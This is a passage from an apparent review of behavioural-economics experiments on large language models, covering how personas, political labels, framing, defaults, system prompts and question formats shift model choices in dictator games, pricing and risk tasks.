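Some of the improvement may come from moving predictions closer to 50%. An agent that gives the same answer every time predicts a share near 0% or 100%, so it is far off whenever it is wrong, and almost any mixture makes the prediction less extreme. In the six original dictator games, guessing 50% every time would have given an error of only 0.074. The published test on the two-stage games compares the mixtures only with agents that had no statement, so it does not show how much of the gain would have come from guessing 50%.

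Some evidence suggests that the content of the statements also matters. Horton and colleagues cite earlier work by Manning and Horton, in which personas based on social preferences improved the fit to human choices in Charness and Rabin's games, while personas based on hobbies or favourite television shows did little to improve it.

### Political views and price rises

A political label specifies an agent's preferences less directly than a statement about payoffs does. In another experiment, Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 after a snowstorm. The question comes from a 1986 study by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, in which about 82% of people judged an increase to $20 unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues described each agent as socialist, leftist, liberal, moderate, conservative or libertarian, and set the new price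 at $16, $20, $40 or $100. They collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations, or 2,400 in total.

GPT-4 might have memorized the shovel question, so the researchers ran three more versions with about 2,400 answers each. They translated the prompt into ten languages. They also had GPT-4 write ten variations with other goods, places or events, such as a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday. For the third version, they asked GPT-4 for ten "adversarial" stories that would lead people to answer differently. The table gives the effect of each label relative to "moderate", on a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair).

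| | Original | Translated | Reworded | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist | −1.44 | −0.60 | −1.01 | −1.17 |
| Leftist | −1.38 | −0.54 | −1.07 | −1.11 |
| Liberal | −0.73 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.65 |
| Conservative | +0.31 | +0.01 | +0.42 | +0.52 |
| Libertarian | +0.86 | +0.85 | +1.22 | +1.21 |
| Each extra dollar | −0.006 | −0.004 | −0.009 | −0.007 |

In the original version, changing "libertarian" to "socialist" lowered the rating by 2.3 points, while raising the new price from $16 to $100 lowered it by about half a point. The labels alone explained 80% of the variation in ratings, and the price alone explained 4%. In about half of the 24 combinations, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times.

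These tests make it unlikely that the results depend on the particular story about shovels. The effect of the labels is also very unlikely to have come from the 1986 study, which reported almost nothing about its participants. But GPT-4 may have learned from other texts that socialists disapprove of price rises, and replacing shovels with bread doesn't remove that association. In the adversarial test, GPT-4 both wrote the stories and answered them, so the test was only as hard as GPT-4 could make it.

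Horton and colleagues argue that learning from existing research is not necessarily a defect. They compare a student who has memorized the solution to one game with a student who has memorized the definition of an equilibrium and can apply it to new games. The source of the association also does not affect the causal estimate.

The same political label can have different effects, however. In the translated prompts, liberal agents were slightly more tolerant of price rises than moderates, perhaps because "liberal" implies support for free markets in many countries. The effect of "conservative" differed between models. In Horton's 2023 version, conservative agents based on text-davinci-003 judged every price rise unfair, while moderates accepted the two smallest. With GPT-4, conservatives were more lenient than moderates.

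### Assigned ability and assigned money

Horton and colleagues also assigned agents different levels of mathematical ability, from "very bad at math" to "a mathematical genius". The agents stated the guaranteed amount they would accept instead of the contents of one box drawn at random from 100. In a second version, all the boxes were opened and the agent received the average of their contents, so there was no risk and the correct answer was that average.

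GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly gave the average value in both versions. When the prompt described them as very bad at math, they overvalued unlikely gains and undervalued likely ones, and showed the reverse pattern for losses. People make similar errors. The description gave no hint about which amounts to accept, so the models must have connected poor mathematical ability with this pattern. The researchers searched the literature for a well-established finding of this kind and found none.

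Every agent had the same $50, so the experiment cannot show whether a monetary endowment changes a model's choices.

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of money in a dictator game. Player A offers player B a share p of a pot. If B accepts, they divide the pot accordingly, and if B refuses, A keeps everything, so a purely selfish A offers nothing. The size of the pot made almost no difference to the share that models offered.

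They ran the game on ten open-weight models: three from Mistral, three from Microsoft's Phi 4 family, two from Meta's Llama 4 family, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. Most models tended to offer about half the pot, but Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. Several models also responded strongly to whether the prompt framed them as a player or an adviser.

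### Demographic personas

Cook and colleagues then tested whether personas change these offers. They drew 60 personas from Nemotron-Personas, a set of fictional profiles that NVIDIA designed to match the US population. One is a 54-year-old secretary with a high-school education who is warm, meticulous and occasionally competitive. None of the personas included a view on how to divide money.

They collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models and calculated how much of the variation in offers was explained by the persona in the prompt. The persona explained 65% of the variation for Gemma 3 in their results table (69% in their text) and between 0.9% and 5.6% for the other six models.

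These percentages measure differences between personas, not the effect of having a persona at all, which was considerable for Gemma 3. In the first-person game, it offered nothing without a persona and a positive amount on average with one. Its offers were lower for personas with a background in business, education or science and engineering. Moving the biography between the system message, which sets general instructions, and the user's message changed Gemma 3's average offer by about 19% of the pot.

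The other models seem to have adopted the persona's voice while keeping their usual offer. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant called Kathleen, it offered 45% of the pot and justified this with professional values and a balance of risks and benefits. An analyst who read only this explanation might think the persona had shaped the offer.

Horton and colleagues suggest that demographic personas might work poorly because they don't specify how to rank the options, as "You only care about your own payoff" does. Given "Respond as a 30-year-old male", the model needs information about how age and sex affect behaviour in this particular game, and without it may fall back on a caricature. The Federal Reserve results fit this explanation, but the two studies used different models, games and answer formats. A direct test would use both kinds of prompt with the same model and game.

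A small effect may also be accurate. If a person's job and home town are weak predictors of generosity, a good simulation should give similar offers for a secretary and an accountant. Cook and colleagues' test measures how much the personas change the models' offers, but we would need human data on the same attributes to judge how much the offers should change.

### Instructions to be rational

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving models a role could make them less biased. They asked 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 16 questions from psychology experiments. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability.

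In one of the preference questions, the model first receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. It then receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same. Most people take the certain option when the question mentions gains and gamble when it mentions losses. Bini and colleagues count the answers as rational if the model takes the certain option both times.

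One treatment added a sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 points for beliefs, though the effect for beliefs was significant only at the 10% level. Asking the model to think of itself as a real-world retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points for preferences and had no significant effect for beliefs.

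These effects are much smaller than those of the dictator-game statements. One likely reason is that "rational" does not indicate which option to choose in the way that "total payoff" does. The model still has to recognize what kind of problem it faces and work out the answer. In some cases there was also less room for improvement, as with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions without being assigned a role.

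Bini and colleagues then added more detailed guidance to the rational-investor role and tested it on three questions about risk. One version added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, from listing the possible levels of wealth to adding up the weighted utilities. This did not reduce the biases. Another version added a summary of prospect theory, which describes how people depart from expected utility, and an instruction to avoid those mistakes. The share of rational answers fell by about 29 points, and the share of human-like errors rose by about 20.

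Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information may have hindered the models. However, the four-step procedure was also fairly long and did not cause a comparable fall, so the content of the summary may be the cause. The summary described in detail how people prefer sure gains and take risks to avoid losses, and the models may have imitated this description despite the warning at the end. The experiment cannot decide between these explanations because the treatment combines a role, a summary and a warning. Testing a summary of equal length on an unrelated topic, and the warning without the summary, would help separate them.

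Bini and colleagues also tried to find out how the roles affect the answers. Each answer included a confidence score and a label for the reasoning as intuitive or analytical. The rational-investor role raised the share of high-confidence answers by 6.6 points and the share labeled analytical by 11.4 points. When the researchers controlled for these two variables, the estimated effect of the role on the answers shrank. They take this as evidence that the role changes the answers by changing confidence and the type of reasoning.

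This conclusion is weaker than the main result. The researchers controlled the role in the prompt but not the confidence or the label, which the model produced along with its choice. If the parts of the answer came in the order in which Bini and colleagues list them, the choice came first, so the confidence and label could not have influenced it. Picking the calculated answer may instead make the model more likely to call its reasoning analytical.

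### How one database records these causes

A database of causal claims in economics covers Horton's 2023 paper. Garg and Fetzer (2025) built it for *Causal Claims in Economics* by using GPT-4o-mini to extract claims from 44,852 working papers. The model summarized the first 30 pages of each paper three times and made three lists of claims from each summary, for nine lists per paper. By default, a claim stays in the data if it appears in at least four of the nine.

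Garg and Fetzer class a claim as causal if the paper supports it with an experiment or with one of several methods for drawing causal conclusions from observational data, such as instrumental variables. Causal language alone does not qualify, and neither does structural estimation. They stress that the database records what papers claim, not whether the claims are true.

The database's entry for Horton's paper lists seven causes of an AI's choices or responses. A diagram marks the claims with causal support in orange, while the table gives only the causes, effects and subject codes. Horton set the conditions himself, so his tests should count as experiments under the rule, but comparing each claim with what he did gives mixed results.

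| Listed cause | Listed effect | What the 2023 experiments support |
|---|---|---|
| Type of endowment | AI's choices | An effect in text-davinci-003, but hardly any in smaller versions |
| Equity preference | AI's choices | An effect in text-davinci-003, though it did not follow the statement in Berk23 |
| Efficiency preference | AI's choices | An effect only in comparison with the other statements |
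| Endowment | AI behavior in dictator games | The same finding as "type of endowment" |
| Framing of scenarios | AI responses | A clear effect in one task and almost none in another |
| Political leanings | AI responses | An effect on fairness ratings in text-davinci-003 |
| No endowment | AI outcomes | No separate effect, since this is the control condition |

The measured effect of telling a model to care about the total payoff depends on the comparison prompt. Text-davinci-003 already chose the larger total without a stated preference, so adding this instruction changed little or nothing. The instruction has an effect only when compared with a prompt that tells the model to care about fairness or its own payoff.

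The claim about framing combines two different results. In the price-gouging task, Horton varied whether the store "raises" or "changes" the price. The wording mattered only for socialist agents at the $20 price, who answered "very unfair" instead of "unfair" when the prompt said "raises". In the road-safety task, presenting an option as the status quo made the model much more likely to choose it.

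Some of the subject codes are wrong. A program assigns each cause and effect the most similar code from a standard classification of economics, and similar words can produce a wrong match. "Equity preference", which here means a concern for fairness, has the code for asset pricing, presumably because "equity" can also mean company shares. "Endowment" has the code for educational finance, and "type of endowment" has the code for insurance. Because their codes differ, the database treats the two endowment terms as separate causes, although both refer to the same statements in the same games.

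The list of seven causes also omits the minimum wage, which Horton tested in a hiring experiment. A simulated employer chose between two dishwashers with different experience and wage demands. Imposing a minimum wage of $15 an hour raised the hired worker's average wage by $1.83 and made the model more likely to pick the experienced candidate.

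## Experiments that change framing, role and question format

Framing experiments describe the same payoffs in different words. An agent that cared only about payoffs would choose the same way under each description, so the baseline prediction is no effect. If a model's choices change with the framing, something other than the payoffs must be responsible. There is no such baseline for preference statements, because a model may simply follow them.

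The argument holds only if the new wording changes neither the payoffs nor what the model could reasonably infer about them. Many published framings don't fully meet this condition.

### Calling an option the status quo

In the road-safety experiment by Horton and colleagues, 24 agents chose how to divide a federal budget between car safety and highway safety. The options were 70/30, 60/40, 50/50 and 30/70. The researchers wrote 12 beliefs about the importance of the two programmes and gave each to one agent who owned a car and one who did not. Five models made 6,999 choices in total.

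Since every split took a turn as the status quo, a model's liking for one particular split cannot produce the effect. The researchers estimated it with a conditional logit model, in which the probability of choosing option j is

P_j = exp(v_j) / Σ_k exp(v_k), with v_j = a × AutoShare_j + b × StatusQuo_j.

AutoShare is the percentage of the budget that goes to car safety, and StatusQuo equals 1 for the current budget and 0 for the other options. If the four options are otherwise equally attractive, the model picks the status quo with probability exp(b) / (exp(b) + 3), which is 25% when b is zero.

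| Model | Estimate of b | Chance of choosing the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.931 | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.911 | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 0.762 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.703 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.316 | 31% |

The published estimates show that DeepSeek leaned toward spending on cars and the other four models toward highways, although the paper's text mistakenly reverses this. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, making an option the status quo changed its value about twice as much as moving 40% of the budget from one programme to the other.

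The description of each option changed along with its label. When the current split was 60/40, that option was described as maintaining present amounts, while 70/30 was described as a cut to the highway programme and an equal rise for cars, so the models may have been avoiding cuts. They also preferred options close to the current budget. When the analysis used distance from the status quo instead of the label, an option 20 percentage points away had about half the odds of being chosen that the status quo had for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version fitted the data almost as well, so the experiment can't clearly distinguish a preference for the current budget from a preference for small changes.

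A current budget is also evidence of how much should be spent, because whoever set it presumably had reasons. An agent that knows little about road safety could sensibly defer to that judgment. The experiment therefore shows that the models responded to the status quo, but it doesn't show that doing so was a mistake.

### Pre-filled answers

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tests whether defaults, pre-filled values that the user can change, influence the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4, in two games. In one game, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, and every token is worth less as the group takes more. In the other, each player contributes between 0 and 30 tokens. If the total reaches 60, the group gets a public good and the players get their contributions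 back. Otherwise, they lose what they contributed.

Each prompt with a default included the pre-filled number and one of four added sentences. The researchers read the probabilities of the possible answers directly from the model's output instead of sampling repeatedly. They measured the pull of a default as the probability that the model answered with that number when it was pre-filled, minus the probability that it did so without a default. The table shows the average pull in percentage points.

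| Sentence about the default | Taking tokens | Contributing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected for you, and you can change it | 53 | 41 |
| Pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 70 | 43 |
| Shown by default, and you select whatever you prefer | 42 | 15 |
| Suggested by the system, and you choose | 70 | 32 |

All four sentences let the model choose freely, but their effects differed widely. One of the defaults in the first game was 26 tokens, a number with no strategic justification. GPT-5.4's probability of answering 26 was 27% when the prompt described the value as "pre-selected" and 88% when it said "pre-filled". Qwen3.5-9B's probability fell from 90% with the "pre-filled" sentence to zero with the permissive one, while GPT-5.1's stayed above 90% throughout.

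The averages reported by Montero-Porras and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that wording matters more than which model makes the choice. Under any single wording, results varied across models and default values with a standard deviation of roughly 30 to 45 points, while the best and worst wordings differed by less than 30 points on average. In the contribution game, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 hardly responded to the default under any wording.

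Following a default can also be reasonable in these games, because the best choice depends on what the other players do. A model might answer as if everyone saw the same pre-filled number and many would keep it. The default may then change the expected payoff of each answer, even though the payoff rules stay the same. Testing a default in a task with no other players would avoid this problem.

### Gains and losses

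The best-known framing effect comes from a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. Respondents choose between a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and one with a certain outcome, described either as saving 200 people or as letting 400 die. As with money, people tend to choose the certain outcome under the gain wording and gamble under the loss wording.

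*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested four problems of this type, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The original set framed the outbreak and the fund only as gains and the storm and the wildfire only as losses, so a difference between the framings could have come from the topic. The researchers therefore wrote a mirrored version of each problem with the opposite framing. They also randomized which option came first.

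All six models chose the safe option less often when the prompt described losses than when it described gains. The table gives the difference in percentage points. In some prompts, the models could open as many as four cards with further details, such as costs and side effects, before choosing.

| Model | No cards | Up to four cards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
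| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |

Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble. Models that had gambled under the loss framing may have switched because of those reasons, which would narrow the gap between framings even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before. The narrower gap therefore doesn't show that information removes the framing effect in most models. The cards also described outcomes both as saved and as lost, and they turned a single question into a two-step conversation. A set of cards balanced between the options would be a better test.

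The researchers also gave 198 students the original four problems, but not the mirrored versions. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 points more often in the gain problems. This gap could reflect the topics or the order of the questions, since the gain problems always came first. The model experiment can rule out both explanations.

The two framings may also differ slightly in meaning, because "200 people are saved" allows for other survivors, while "400 people will die" does not. With cards available, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had almost no gap except in the outbreak problem, where the mention of deaths led them to gamble more. The models may also have recognized that problem, since it resembles the famous original. Paraphrasing the problems without changing the framing mattered too. Without cards, the gap varied across wordings by 7 to 50 points, depending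 on the model.

In the problems with a one-in-three chance, both options save 200 on average. A model that maximizes the expected number saved could therefore choose between them based on the wording without lowering that number. These gaps are evidence that wording affects choices, but not that a model would accept a lower expected payoff because of it.

### When the situation changes with the words

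In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) found that the effect of framing a choice as a loss depends heavily on the story. Payne gave GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two settings of Claude Sonnet 4 a choice between a safe, a moderate and a risky option, all with the same expected value. In a story about a sports final, the models chose the riskiest option 86% of the time when their team was losing and 1% of the time when the game was tied. In a story about changing careers, the loss framing made them more cautious. They chose the safe option 87% of the time under the loss framing and 42% under the gain framing. In a story about a business merger, the framing made almost no difference.

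The two versions of the sports question describe different games, so the large difference in results may not be a framing effect. In one version the score is tied with two minutes left, and in the other the team trails by 15 points. The options have equal expected value in points but don't give equal chances of winning the championship. A small certain lead may win a tied game, but preventing the opponent from adding half a point does nothing for a team that is 15 behind. A coach who wants to win therefore has good reason to take more risk when losing.

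Payne also tested GPT-4o and o3 on purely mathematical versions and found that the effect disappeared. He concludes that the bias is embedded in the language of the scenarios. But the mathematical versions remove the score as well as the language, so the test does not separate the influence of the words from that of the situation. *Framing Matters* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work on LLMs for tending to confuse framing with persuasion or with changes to the facts.

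### Player or adviser

Giving money away in a dictator game lowers the giver's own payoff, so changing the model's role can reveal more than how it chooses between options with equal payoffs. Cook and colleagues compared three prompts for their version of the game. The first addressed the model as a player dividing money with the user ("between us"). The second described players A and B and told the model, "You are Player A." The third asked the model to help Player A decide. The researchers collected about 120 answers from each model and used a regression to estimate the effect of each prompt. The table shows approximate offers, as a share of the pot, for seven of the ten models.

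| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Playing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Having the model play as Player A rather than advise Player A raised the offer by 0.43 of the pot in Mistral Small 3.1 and by 0.46 in Mistral Small 3.2. In Gemma 3, the difference was 0.00.

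The adviser prompt changes the model's role, but it also ends with a reminder, absent from the player prompt, that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible. That goal alone could explain the offers near zero, so the result doesn't establish that these models are generous with their own money but ruthless with a client's. Adding the reminder to the player prompt, or removing it from the adviser prompt, would show whether the role or the goal matters.

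The two player prompts are easier to compare because neither states a goal. They still differ in whether the recipient is the user or a stranger called Player B, and only one uses the phrase "bargaining game". If models gave money away to please the user, they should offer more when the user is the recipient. Llama 4 Maverick did, but both Mistral Small models offered the user considerably less than they offered Player B.

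### The pie game as a negative control

A negative control is a comparison in which the factor should have no effect if the researcher's interpretation is correct. Cook and colleagues used one they call the pie game. Player A divides the pot into two parts, and player B then picks one. A selfish player A should cut the pot in half, because B will otherwise take the larger part. A fair-minded player would do the same. If the role changes only how much weight a model gives to its own payoff, it should not change how the model divides the pot.

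The prediction held for all eight models in the published results, which leave out the two Llama models. Changing the perspective moved the division by at most about 4% of the pot, and the estimated baselines were between 49% and 60%. Mistral Small 3.2 offered 6% when advising the dictator but divided the pot about evenly as an adviser.

The pie game control makes it unlikely that the adviser prompt just made the Mistral models answer with a number near zero or misread what p stood for, because either error would probably have appeared in the pie game too. But the control cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of the instruction to maximize points, because a maximizer also divides the pie equally. It also doesn't show that a model understands the game, since a model that answered "half" to any question about dividing money would pass.

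### Dividing money without saying so

Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game as other transactions, a technique they call prompt masking. In one version, the user has come back from Japan with yen and can exchange them for, say, $1,000. A friend offers to buy the yen, and the user has to decide on a discount. If the friend refuses, the user exchanges the yen for the full $1,000. With a discount of 20%, the friend pays $800 and gains $200, which matches the payoffs of a dictator game in which player A offers 20% of a $1,000 pot.

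The yen prompt lowered the estimated offer from 30% to 16% for Phi 4 Reasoning and from 35% to 13% for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, compared with the adviser prompt for the ordinary game. The yen prompt doesn't remind the model to maximize points, so a more explicit goal cannot explain the drop. Phi 4's offer stayed at 53%. OLMo 2 offered 39%, but about 17% when the prompt also asked for its reasons, so asking for an explanation is itself an experimental treatment.

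The Llama 4 models offered nothing in the yen version, whereas Scout had offered about 45% as a player. Much of this difference may come from the change of role rather than from masking, because the yen prompt also asks for advice ("What should I choose for p?"), and both Llama models had already offered close to nothing as advisers.

Disguising the game also changes the moral situation. In the dictator game, two players "must divide" a pot that neither has earned. In the yen version, the user owns the money and the other person wants a bargain. Most people would more readily accept that you owe someone half of a windfall than half of your holiday money. In another disguised version, a tenant asks how much of a rent reduction the landlord will offer, so the model has to predict someone else's behaviour rather than make a decision.

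Cook and colleagues suggest that the masks work partly by increasing social distance, since people tend to be less generous to strangers. They tested this fairly cleanly with two yen prompts, one describing the buyer as a best friend and the other as an acquaintance. Offers differed by at most about 2% of the pot in the five models they report, and the difference was not statistically significant in any model whose offers varied. Social distance therefore does not seem to be what reduced the offers, at least in this setting. Their other explanation is that the masks keep models from recalling the academic literature on dictator games, which some models mentioned in their reasoning.

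### System prompts, amounts and units

Most commercial assistants run with a system prompt that the user doesn't see. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units in a dictator game. One system prompt was empty, three were very short, and four came from products of DeepSeek, Anthropic, xAI and Google. The researchers changed one factor at a time and held the others at their defaults, which were the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", an amount of 10, and dollars as the unit. They wrote ten neutral versions of the question and ran each ten times, for up to 100 answers per model and condition.

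The eight models mostly divided the money equally, whereas people in such experiments give away about 28% on average. The short system prompts made little difference except to Mixtral, but DeepSeek's prompt made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prompt from xAI's Grok had a similar effect on these two, while Anthropic's changed little. The paper is inconsistent about Llama 3, listing it both among the models that became more generous and among those that did not change significantly.

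A product's system prompt contains many instructions, so we can't tell from these results which of them increased generosity. The short prompts are poor controls for this purpose because they differ in length as well as content. Removing one instruction at a time from DeepSeek's prompt would better show which ones matter. A company that deploys an agent, though, may care mainly about the effect of the complete prompt.

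Changing the amount or the unit usually changes the stakes. Ten bitcoins, for example, are worth far more than ten dollars. In one comparison that kept the stakes the same, Gemini was much more generous when the unit was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin". Gemini also gave away a larger share of larger amounts, whereas people tend to give a smaller share.

Each model answered in free text and then converted its own answer into numbers. If a system prompt or a unit made an answer harder to interpret, conversion errors could look like changes in generosity. Having one independent model, or human readers, convert a sample of the answers would test for this.

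### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

The format of a question can change people's answers even when the options are worded identically. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a safer gamble over a riskier one but ask a higher price to sell the riskier one, which no fixed ranking of the two gambles can explain. The gambles might be, for example, an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32, both worth $8 on average.

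A preregistered but still preliminary experiment from 2026 repeated this test on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 such pairs and 8 control pairs, three prompt formats, and each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings. For each pair, the experimenter asked in separate conversations which gamble the model preferred and what selling price it would put on each, with ten samples of each question, for a total of 25,920 calls.

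Let c be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and v the probability that the model prices the safer gamble higher, with ties split evenly. The rate of inconsistency is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time and prices it higher 35% of the time, and the two answers are independent, they disagree 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59%, of the time. Part of this could be noise, since a model that answered both questions by tossing a coin would score 50%. The experimenter therefore also calculated the lowest possible disagreement rate, |c − v|, where c is how often the model chooses the safer gamble and v is how often it prices that gamble higher. This minimum is 45% in the example and zero for the coin-tosser.

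| Main prompt format | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Smallest disagreement compatible with the answers | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Most of the disagreement went in the same direction as in people, whereas noise would produce disagreement in both directions. More reasoning reduced the inconsistency in all four models but did not eliminate it. The smallest possible disagreement fell by only 7 points, so much of the improvement may come from steadier answers.

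In the eight control pairs, one gamble was clearly better than the other. These pairs are a negative control, because a model that gives more weight to probabilities when choosing and to prizes when pricing should still answer consistently when probability and prize don't conflict. Inconsistency was low on these pairs, which suggests that the models could compare gambles in general and that the problem arises when probability and prize favor different gambles.

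A question about price may draw attention to the dollar amounts, as psychologists have proposed for people. The models may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of the original experiments. Each answer came from a separate conversation, so the test shows only that a model's choices and prices do not fit one ranking on average. A model might not contradict itself within a conversation, where it could see its earlier answer.

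### Separating risk from complexity

People tend to overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, and economists usually attribute this to attitudes toward risk. Ryan Oprea challenged that explanation with a box task, which Horton and colleagues later gave to agents of different mathematical ability. In the "lottery" version, participants receive the contents of one of 100 boxes drawn at random, while in the riskless "mirror" version they receive the average of all 100. If 10 boxes hold $25 and the rest are empty, the mirror is worth exactly $2.50. Participants misvalued the mirror in much the same way as the lottery, and Oprea concluded that the pattern comes from the difficulty of the calculation.

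The logic is that of a negative control. Attitudes to risk can affect the value of the lottery but not of the mirror. If calculation errors are the same in both, subtracting the mirror error from the lottery error leaves the part that is due to risk:

effect of risk = (lottery answer − average) − (mirror answer − average).

Horton and colleagues collected 15,200 answers from five models, testing 19 probabilities from 5% to 95%, for both gains and losses. Three of the models mostly gave the average unless described as very bad at math, while two weaker ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, made pronounced human-like errors. In every model, the lottery and mirror answers moved together and the pattern never appeared in the lottery alone, so by this measure the effect of risk was small.

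Other researchers explain the human result differently. They argue that Oprea's participants misunderstood the mirror and treated it as an ordinary lottery. If so, attitudes to risk would affect both versions, and subtracting one from the other would remove the effect it is meant to measure. Horton and colleagues consider this unlikely for the models, because the more capable ones answered correctly until the prompt told them they were bad at math, so they must have understood the mirror without that description. But an agent playing someone who is bad at math might also play someone who misreads instructions. Asking each agent whether its payment depended on chance would help check this. Horton and colleagues say that only data from people can settle the dispute about people.

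### No general level of susceptibility

The models usually respond in the same direction as people, where there are human results to compare. They favour the status quo, gamble more when a problem mentions losses, and put a higher price on risky gambles than on the safe ones they choose. Payne's career story is the clearest exception. Generosity in dictator games is harder to summarize, because many models give more than people do and the prompts that change the amount differ between models.

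The size of an effect in one task is a poor predictor of its size in another. GPT-4o had the weakest status quo effect of five models, yet changing gains to losses moved its choices by 41 points. Under the "pre-selected" sentence, defaults pulled GPT-5.4's choices by an average of 63 points when it took tokens from a shared resource, but by only 4 points when it contributed tokens. Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern. Gemma 3 shared nothing in any of the three roles, though earlier tests found that a persona could make it share. Ranking models by a single susceptibility score would hide these differences.

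There is little evidence on the newest models. The preference-reversal test and the study of defaults cover models from 2026, but Chandramouli and Gernand tested older ones in November 2026 and used Claude Opus 5.5 only to write paraphrases. They had their models answer without extended reasoning, as did Montero-Porras and colleagues. This could matter a great deal, because a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik found that reasoning models were largely insensitive to gain and loss framing.

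## Experiments that vary many product features at once

A shopping agent usually compares products that differ in price, rating, position and labels at once. In a factorial design, researchers vary several features independently within one experiment, so that each value of one feature appears alongside every value of the others. Varying one feature at a time would require a separate experiment for each feature and would not show how their effects combine.

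### A hiring decision in 24 versions

Horton and colleagues' hiring task has few enough variations that they could run every combination. In the February 2026 version, where the simulated employer must hire someone, one dishwasher has a year of experience and asks for one of six wages from $12 to $17 an hour, while the other has no experience and asks for $13. In half of the scenarios, a minimum wage raises any request below $15 to $15. Half of the prompts mention that applicants typically ask for $12. The six wages, two minimum-wage conditions and two prompt versions make 24 scenarios, and the researchers ran each five times on 43 models.

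The minimum wage raised the hired worker's pay by $1.31 an hour when the prompt left out the typical wage and by $1.98 when the prompt included it. Increases of this size could occur even if the minimum wage didn't change whom the employer hired. An employer who always hired the inexperienced applicant would pay exactly $2 more under the minimum wage, and one who always hired the experienced applicant would pay $1 more on average.

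The effect on experience is more informative. Applicants have either one year of experience or none, so the average experience of those hired equals the share of experienced hires. The minimum wage raised this share by 8.1 percentage points without the typical wage and by 26.5 points with it. Horton found a shift in the same direction in a field experiment that randomly assigned minimum wages to employers in an online labour market.

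The gap between 26.5 and 8.1 points is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. For two factors that are each present (1) or absent (0), it equals

[P(1,1) − P(0,1)] − [P(1,0) − P(0,0)],

where P(a,b) is the probability of the choice when the first factor has value a and the second has value b. Here the interaction is 18.4 points. Perhaps the figure of $12 makes an experienced applicant who asks for $17 look overpriced, and the minimum wage then helps by narrowing the gap between the two requests.

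Averaged over both versions of the prompt, the minimum wage raised the share of experienced hires by 17.3 points. That average depends on the researchers' decision to mention the typical wage in half of the prompts. If they had mentioned it in one prompt out of ten, the average effect for the same models would have been about 10 points.

### The average marginal component effect

An experiment with many features has too many combinations to run them all. Eight products can be listed in 40,320 orders, even if their prices stay fixed. Researchers therefore draw the features at random for each trial. Market researchers and political scientists use the same method when they ask people to choose between products or candidates with randomly drawn attributes, and they call it a conjoint experiment.

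The usual summary of such an experiment is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For a feature that changes from value a to value b, it is

AMCE = Σ_r Pr(r) × [P(choice | b, r) − P(choice | a, r)].

r stands for everything else in the trial, including the features of the rival products, and Pr(r) is how often the random draws produce that combination. If the draws are independent, the estimate is the rate at which the model chose products with value b minus the rate for products with value a. The experimenter sets Pr(r), so two experiments on the same model can give different averages that are both correct.

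### A mock shop with random listings

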